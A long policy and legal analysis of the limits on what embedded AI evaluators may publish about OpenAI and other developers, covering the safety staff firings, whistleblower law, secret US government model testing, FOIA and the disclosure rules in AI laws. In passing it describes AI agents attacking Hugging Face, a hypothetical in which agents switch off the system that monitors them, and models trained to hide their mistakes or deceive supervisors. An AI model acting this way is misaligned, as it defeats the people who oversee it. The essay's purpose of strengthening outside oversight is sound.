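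Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a casual remark or one employee's mistaken theory from appearing as an established fact. But some facts, such as why a team ignored a warning, exist mainly in people's memories. If OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions, but not what the employee had said.

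According to NPR, Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on a pre-approved list. An employee with a complaint about management would have good reason to avoid them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps if an evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but not if the employee wants to remain anonymous.

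Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. The restriction applies whether or not a result would reveal a secret. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its supervisors, it would have to leave that out of the public report, even if it could describe the behavior without mentioning how OpenAI trained the model.

### The December deadline for hiring auditors

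In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies separately pledged to the US government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic had signed the accord by mid-October. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping its own commitments under the accord. News reports on December 6 gave December 31 as the deadline for hiring outside auditors.

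As Anthropic describes it, the pledge covers working with outsiders but does not mention what they may publish. A company could apparently keep the pledge with a contract that makes every finding confidential. The auditors might still help the company fix problems, but the public would have to rely on the company's word.

A law could give embedded evaluators a right to publish. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in November, including placing evaluators inside frontier developers. For now, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms.

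### How the terms compare

The table compares what evaluators and researchers asked for in September with what the companies said they would accept and what OpenAI has agreed to.

| Issue | Proposals from evaluators and researchers | The companies' stated positions | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | AI Evaluator Forum: critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety | Amodei: commercial or security sensitivity, legal privilege and third-party confidentiality | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
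| Who decides | The evaluator keeps editorial control, and the developer has a narrow right to redact | Anthropic lets established evaluators decide but approves new firms' reports. OpenAI removes secret details without approving whole reports | OpenAI requests redactions. Transluce can take disputes to executives and the safety committee |
| Time limits | AI Evaluator Forum: a time-limited redaction process. Charnock and colleagues: a detailed report at least every quarter | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication | OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods. Transluce mentions no date when redactions expire |
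| Visibility of cuts | Charnock and colleagues: a statement of whether redactions are material | OpenAI: evaluators can say when it has made large cuts | Apollo and Transluce can explain how cuts affected their conclusions |
| Power to block a report | None, apart from the limited right to redact | Anthropic can refuse to approve a new firm's report | Neither Apollo nor Transluce describes a right to block a whole report, but each has to leave out certain kinds of findings |

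The biggest improvement over OpenAI's older contracts is that evaluators can tell readers about the limits on their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This gives OpenAI a reason to redact sparingly, because a public complaint about heavy redactions could embarrass the company more than some of the deleted findings would. That incentive would weaken if readers came to see such disclosures as routine.

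The evaluators gained much less on the grounds for redaction. The letter's terms would let a developer redact a passage only after showing that it threatened an important interest, whereas Transluce's agreement seems to allow the redaction of any information that is not already public.

### When evidence of a risk reveals a trade secret

The companies' best argument for broad redaction rights is that competitors often want the facts that outsiders need to judge a model's risks. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

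Embedded evaluations make this problem worse. An outside evaluator testing a finished model usually doesn't need to know how the company built it to report that it lied, but Apollo has to find out whether training encouraged subversion. Suppose it discovers that one set of training tasks rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. To prove this, Apollo might need to describe the tasks, the scoring rules and how the model's behavior changed during training. A competitor could learn a good deal about OpenAI's methods from that description.

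Removing the evidence also has drawbacks. If Apollo could publish only its conclusion, other researchers could not check whether the scoring rules had caused the behavior or whether Apollo had misread the data. They would have to rely on Apollo's reputation, and OpenAI could publicly dispute the finding while the evidence supporting it stayed confidential.

But the overlap is rarely complete. Apollo could reveal that the training tasks rewarded concealment, how often the model concealed its mistakes afterward and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, without revealing the exact scoring rules. The federal court in California did something similar for Anthropic when it made the total amount of training text public but sealed the detailed breakdown. A company that wants to remove the conclusion as well should have to explain what a competitor could learn from it.

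In early November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. Its publication suggests that evaluators can report conclusions even on a very sensitive subject. Competitors would like to have this information, but so would anyone worried about AI systems building their successors, and NPR reports that the findings raised concerns in the field. One company's cooperation doesn't prove that the same approach would work everywhere, but it weakens the claim that commercially sensitive topics have to stay entirely private.

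A right to edit reports would do little to stop evaluators from taking secrets to rivals, because someone who wants to pass a training method to a competitor does not need to put it in a public report. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, keeping them away from unrelated work and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. They also point out that a company can protect its systems better when evaluators work on its premises than when they connect remotely. OpenAI has adopted cooling-off periods, which should reduce its need to control publication to prevent such leaks.

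Security also justifies caution, but for fewer findings than companies might suggest. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it is clearly undesirable, could give attackers meaningful help in the near term and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce normally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks that work across many kinds of requests, before it tells the public. Most of the problems Transluce finds are behavioral flaws that do not meet this definition. For example, a report that a model flatters its users or misleads them about its work gives attackers little to exploit.

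A company's interest in secrecy sometimes conflicts directly with the public's interest in safety. If a common training method makes models deceptive, for example, competitors that use it need to know. OpenAI might reasonably object that the warning would reveal its own choice of method and save its rivals an expensive mistake, but everyone else would benefit if the rivals avoided that mistake. None of the published grounds for redaction clearly settles such a conflict. An evaluator could describe the danger without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one it was.

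The overlap argument also gets weaker as information ages. A scoring method that gives OpenAI an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. The court in Anthropic's case unsealed parts of a two-year-old memo partly because of its age. An agreement could require OpenAI to reconsider each redaction after six or twelve months.

The argument is even weaker support for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, yet OpenAI let METR publish a detailed account of what the agents did. If Transluce found similar behavior in an internal model during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI's safety committee but not a company whose systems might be attacked next.

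## The OpenAI dismissals and the law on breaking a confidentiality agreement

On October 1, 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with outside evaluators over what they could publish, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and the dispute soon centered on METR. But the public evidence about METR comes from Korbak, and he is the only one of the three it concerns.

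### What OpenAI and the researchers have said

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not say what the information was or who had received it, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9, the company called the matter a breach of trust and said it had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

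The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

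Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and coordinated with board members and top executives. They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

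Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI allowed METR to see much confidential material, so Korbak could have broken the rules only by sharing more than OpenAI had approved or by sharing approved material in the wrong way. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. A detailed account could expose the same information again, invade the researchers' privacy or affect a future lawsuit. But its silence also leaves the remaining staff unsure what they are allowed to do. The researchers warned OpenAI's safety committee and two of its advisory groups that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on working with outside organizations. They have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal,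 but the danger they describe is plausible. An embedded evaluator learns much less if employees think they could be fired for talking candidly.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators' access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the same two positions in late October. But OpenAI continued the relationship, choosing METR as an embedded assessor in November, and no public evidence shows that the dismissals made the evaluators' terms worse.

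### Reports that US law protects

California employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. Whistleblower laws forbid firing people for making certain reports, but most cover only reports of legal violations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this leaves a gap for AI, because a model may be dangerous without violating any law. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after news coverage, without a court order.

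The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives narrow protection to anyone who knows a trade secret, including an outside evaluator. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The person can also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

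This immunity does not cover telling a journalist, posting a report online or warning another AI company. It also doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law. Because the immunity refers only to trade secret law, a developer could still sue for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce the contract.

Someone who relies on the immunity may also have to prove that it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken internal documents and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the lawsuit because of the immunity. The judge refused because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

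California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report some dangers that are not illegal. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish one who does. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53. In both cases, they need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

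They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not protect reports to the press or to outside evaluators. Korbak has not said that he was acting as a whistleblower. Even if he had told METR about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not have protected that conversation.

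The law also covers few people, because only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. Safety researchers at OpenAI probably do, but an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Earlier drafts included contractors and unpaid advisers, which might have covered some outside evaluators, but the final version excludes both groups.

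### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

American courts can refuse to enforce all or part of an NDA if the public interest clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. The argument against enforcement is strongest when a company uses an NDA to keep people from talking to the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), for example, a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from giving information to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination.

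An older case about an oil well more closely resembles an AI evaluator's situation. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), the owners of a well hired a surveying company to measure the path of the hole and made it promise to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ended beneath a neighbor's land. The company told the neighbor, and the owners sued it for breaking its promise. The Tenth Circuit refused to enforce the promise, reasoning that the law should not help people conceal the taking of someone else's oil.

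An evaluator who discovered that a developer's agents were breaking into another company's systems could make a similar argument for warning that company. But the surveyors revealed apparent wrongdoing, and they told the party whose property was at stake rather than the public. A court might decide differently if an evaluator published evidence of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone and that no law required the developer to fix.

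Courts also look at how much confidential material a person takes or reveals. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company files. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that whistleblowers who take documents might deserve protection, but enforced the confidentiality agreement because the employee had copied far more than the fraud claim could justify. An evaluator with broad access to a developer's systems should therefore keep any report to the authorities as narrow as possible.

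The public-policy argument has a serious practical weakness because a judge usually rules on it only after the disclosure. Evaluators have to decide whether to speak without knowing how the judge will rule, and by the time of the ruling they may already face a lawsuit, legal bills and the loss of future access.

### The federal whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley with sponsors from both parties, would create federal protections specifically for people working in AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person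 inside the company. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. An NDA could not take these rights away.

The bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026. Outside support for the bill includes a letter from 22 groups, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley argues that restrictive NDAs discourage workers from taking their concerns to the government.

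The bill would do little for most outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, but METR's staff work for METR, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill does not cover such evaluators in their dealings with the developer they are testing. The wording seems to protect them from their own employer. If METR fired a researcher for reporting a developer to a regulator, the researcher could complain, but the bill would not stop the developer from refusing to work with METR again. An individual the developer hired directly as a contractor would have much better protection.

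Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They also want to ban contract terms that discourage protected reports, as a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already does for reports of securities violations. The current bill would make an NDA unenforceable against a protected report, but many people would never make the report if they thought the NDA was binding.

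Their most ambitious proposal would protect some public disclosures, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States. A whistleblower could go public if official channels had failed, if using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if there was an imminent and serious danger. European Union law already has similar rules for people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including people who work for contractors.

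Developers could reasonably object that an evaluator might be honestly mistaken and that nobody can take a trade secret back once it is online. Requiring evaluators to try official channels first would reduce these risks, though an evaluator who expected retaliation could skip that step. A narrower rule could protect a public warning about the danger but not the publication of technical details that are unnecessary for understanding it.

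### What an evaluator could lawfully do about an unfixed danger

Suppose an evaluator from a nonprofit is working without pay at a developer in California. The evaluator finds that the company's AI agents have switched off the system that monitors them several times. Managers decline to fix the problem because it would delay a new model. The contract forbids publishing anything about internal models.

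The evaluator's legal protection depends largely on whether the developer may have broken the law. If the developer has told the public that the monitors cover all its agents, the evaluator might suspect a violation of SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. If the developer has said nothing about the monitors, there may be no violation to report, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not apply.

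| Route | Legal position | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Go to senior managers or the board's safety committee | Allowed if the contract provides for it, as Transluce's does | The company can still decide to do nothing |
| Consult a lawyer | Immune from trade secret claims if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation | The lawyer can advise the evaluator but cannot publish the secret |
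| Report in confidence to the state attorney general or a federal agency | The same immunity, plus a strong public-policy argument against enforcing the NDA | Officials may lack the power, staff or interest to act, and may keep the report confidential |
| Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | It accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but SB 53 gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation | The danger may not meet the law's definition of an incident |
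| Report to the SEC | The company may not use an NDA to impede the report | It helps only if the company may have violated securities law, for example by misleading investors |
| Tell a member of Congress in confidence | Probably the same immunity as for other officials | The member could reveal the danger in a hearing but does not have to |
| File a lawsuit under seal | Immune from trade secret claims over the filing | The evaluator needs a valid legal claim, and a judge may keep the file closed |
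| Tell readers that the contract limited the report | Allowed if the contract permits it | Readers learn that something is missing, but not that the monitors failed |
| Look for the same flaw in a public model | Usually allowed after release, subject to the contract and terms of use | An outsider cannot test the company's internal monitoring |

The evaluator would be wise to see a lawyer before contacting anyone outside the company, and then to give officials only the records they need to understand the problem. If the officials do nothing, the evaluator still has no clear legal right to warn the public.

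Publishing anyway would mean relying on a court to find the NDA unenforceable. The developer could seek damages and an order to take the report down. But if it sued in open court, it would have to persuade a judge to seal the details of the danger, and the lawsuit might attract more attention than the original report. A developer can avoid much of that risk by writing a contract that sends any dispute to private arbitration.

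## US government model tests whose results are withheld

An evaluator who reports a danger to federal officials can't be sure that the public will hear about it. The US government tests frontier models itself, and since June 2026 it has kept the results largely secret. No law requires developers to submit their models, so government testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as METR does.

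### The Commerce Department's testing center

A small center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the tests. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

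Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the center test their models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the center had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

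The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that developers will supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails. A group from several agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, will assess these versions. These officials can presumably use classified weapons knowledge that most private evaluators lack. The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has the right to stop the center from publishing a result.

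By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it has published detailed results for only a handful of models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described all of the evaluations as published, but NIST's figure was for completed evaluations.

In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under the Trump administration, the center's most detailed public reports have been about Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a group of American models. In 2026, it published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro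 with other models on nine public benchmarks and an internal programming test.

Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the center can test them without the company's permission and without receiving any secrets. The leading American models are closed, and the center sees them before release only because their developers cooperate. But the administration also wants to show that the United States is ahead in AI, and reporting a Chinese model's weaknesses serves that aim much better than reporting an American model's.

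### The end of public reports

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. About a week later, news outlets reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

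Mahasenan (2026) reports in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the tests continued, but that their results went only to other parts of the government for national security reasons. The Standing named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the directive and said it would last until the administration had put the June order into effect. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote about the reported halt that month in the *CAISI Letter* (2026). The center was still not publishing in November, three months after the administration had finished the main document the order called for.

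The administration could have good reasons to withhold some results. Attackers might learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, and developers who knew the test questions could train their models to pass. These are reasons to leave out details, but they don't explain why the center should publish nothing about leading models. Developers already publish some of their own cyberattack scores in system cards.

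The public also needs the results more now that officials can take a model off the market. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that has sued over the secrecy, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on June 12 that led the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. A published evaluation could have helped outsiders judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the suspension and whether it was safe to end it.

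### A framework that only participants can read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A developer would ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the government could have up to 30 days of exclusive access, and selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before everyone else. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

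The White House said in early August that it had finished its AI model evaluation framework on time, but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set the rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure, so the public can't read what participants must keep secret under those rules.

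Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on it said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). It left out open models, but the administration was soon considering adding them.

TNW, a technology news site, reported that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covering a model were classified but the framework itself was not. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that others defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. The second reason is weak, since the government could publish a dated version and update it later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there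 might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works.

Londoño (2026) made a similar case in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. In this view, an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. Outsiders can't check whether the testers are competent or their assumptions are sound without knowing who the testers are and what criteria they use. Outsiders may also suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that officials rejected a model for political reasons. Londoño would still let the government withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

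Londoño goes too far in calling such a framework worse than none. A secret test can still protect people if it leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw. But it gives the public little reason to trust the result, and a company could benefit from appearing to have the government's approval when outsiders don't know what the government checked.

The objection has support on the left and right. In September, more than two dozen organizations from both sides asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). According to TNW, the groups disagreed about how to regulate AI but argued that the government had a basic responsibility to explain how it reviews frontier models. Their request followed the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's release of Astra, which had made the secrecy harder to defend.

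The groups asked for the framework, not the test results. If the White House agreed, the public would learn how it reviews a model but still might not learn whether any particular model had done badly.

### Testers who report to the White House

In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the White House had gained more influence over the center. Two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

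A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months before that, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

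Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both could be right, and the secrecy makes it hard to find out. If the center published its results, other evaluators could compare them with their own tests and might notice if a finding seemed too mild.

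Cairncross is also in an awkward position because he helps oversee the testers, reportedly helped stop them from publishing, and runs the office that later refused to release the framework. This leaves few people inside the government with both the authority and a reason to argue for disclosure, though it does not prove that he has interfered with a test.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7, Protect Democracy used FOIA to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program.

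Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to FOIA requests, but they often take much longer. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, arguing that new models were going through the secret process every few weeks and that the information would soon be out of date.

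The government sent 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government announced that it had found 30 relevant records and would withhold all of them in full (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

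| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, another secrecy law, and internal advice |
| Draft of the executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 pages | National security, another secrecy law, and confidential business information |

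The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but officials had reportedly said in August that the framework was unclassified, so the government will have to explain how the exemption applies. It may also struggle to use the exemption for internal advice, which mainly protects discussions before a decision, because it had finished the framework and shown it to companies.

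No judge has ruled on these claims yet. The agency must prove that an exemption applies, but it can do so with sworn statements that explain its reasons in reasonable detail (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Judges can read the withheld documents themselves, but they don't have to.

The lawsuit at least required the government to list each withheld record with its date, length and the reason for withholding it, so the public now knows that the framework is seven pages long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* included no such list. But Protect Democracy did not request test results, and the government has published no similar list of the evaluations it is keeping secret.

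### How FOIA protects company data

The government is withholding the messages about trusted partners partly under Exemption 4, which would also matter if someone requested the center's test results. The exemption covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person or company. The government says it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

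For decades, when companies were required to submit business information, courts generally protected it only if releasing it would make such information harder to collect in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received through the food stamp program. The trial judge found that releasing the figures might cause the stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to disclose them. A grocery trade group appealed.

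Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required disclosure to cause genuine harm to the business. He feared that officials would otherwise withhold information out of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

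AI developers can easily meet the majority's test because they keep unreleased models and training methods private and can ask for a promise of confidentiality before sharing anything. The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar rule to information that companies submit voluntarily, so the ruling may have made less difference to AI developers than to other companies.

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that a FOIA exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit applied this rule to Exemption 4 and looked for foreseeable harm to the company's commercial interests, which is easier to prove than substantial competitive harm.

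Once the agency has met these requirements, the judge does not weigh the company's interests against the public's, although a judge must do so before sealing a court record. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999), a consumer group wanted records about drugs that companies had stopped developing because of health or safety problems. It argued that releasing the records would keep other companies from repeating those mistakes and endangering patients. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider that benefit because Congress had already balanced the public and private interests when it wrote the exemption.

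An AI developer could use the same reasoning to keep its submissions secret. Suppose the developer told the center that one of its training methods had made a model deceptive, and other companies were about to adopt that method. Under Exemption 4, the danger to those companies' customers would not count in favor of release. The center could not choose to publish the information either, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

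The center's own findings may be easier to obtain. Exemption 4 protects information that the government gets from someone else, but the center produces its test scores itself. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of emergency loans to banks, partly because the details came from the Fed's own decisions. The center could still redact any part of a test report that revealed what a developer had told it, and it could try to withhold the rest on national security grounds.

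### What the UK institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation and works on national security risks, but it has published more about its findings. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models, which it did not name, and concluded that all of them were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The report warned the public about a common weakness without embarrassing any one company, but it did not help customers choose a safer product.

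The institute later named the two models it had tested with the Americans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of testing, again left most results anonymous. The institute said its testers had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system they tested, though some systems had become much harder to break.

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says the institute planned to publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The institute would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. The policy does not promise a report on every model, and "sensitive" is vague enough that it could cover almost anything embarrassing. But the policy at least starts from the idea that the public should see some results.

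British law also gives the public a better argument for obtaining company information. To use the commercial interests exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials must normally show that disclosure would be likely to harm those interests. Even then, they must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is greater. The same public interest test applies to trade secrets and national security. The exemption for information received in confidence has no such test in the statute, although courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a duty of confidence is enforceable. A developer that insists on confidentiality could therefore still keep a good deal secret.

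| Question | US center and framework | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what stays secret? | The administration, and possibly developers under their unpublished agreements | The institute, within any confidentiality terms it accepts from developers |
| On what grounds? | Mainly national security, along with business confidentiality and internal advice | Proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and test methods |
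| Who has to justify the secrecy? | The agency, if someone makes a FOIA request | The government, if someone makes a request, and it often has to address the public interest too |
| Can readers see that something is missing? | They have a list of the withheld framework records, but not of the withheld tests | They know what kinds of information the institute leaves out, but not each omission |
| Does the secrecy end, and can anyone challenge it? | The administration has announced no end date, but a requester can sue | The policy sets no end date, but a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal |

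## Redaction rules in American and European AI laws

The US testing center and the UK institute both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither can order a company to publish anything. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to publish some information about the dangers of their models. Each law also deals in some way with outside evaluations, and each lets the developer cut material before publication. The California and EU laws already apply to frontier developers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the disclosure duties in Illinois start a year later.

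### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its disclosure rules apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A company of that size must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, the same category of very large disasters that limits the law's protection for employees. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days.

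The company must also publish a transparency report with each new model and can include it in the system card. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

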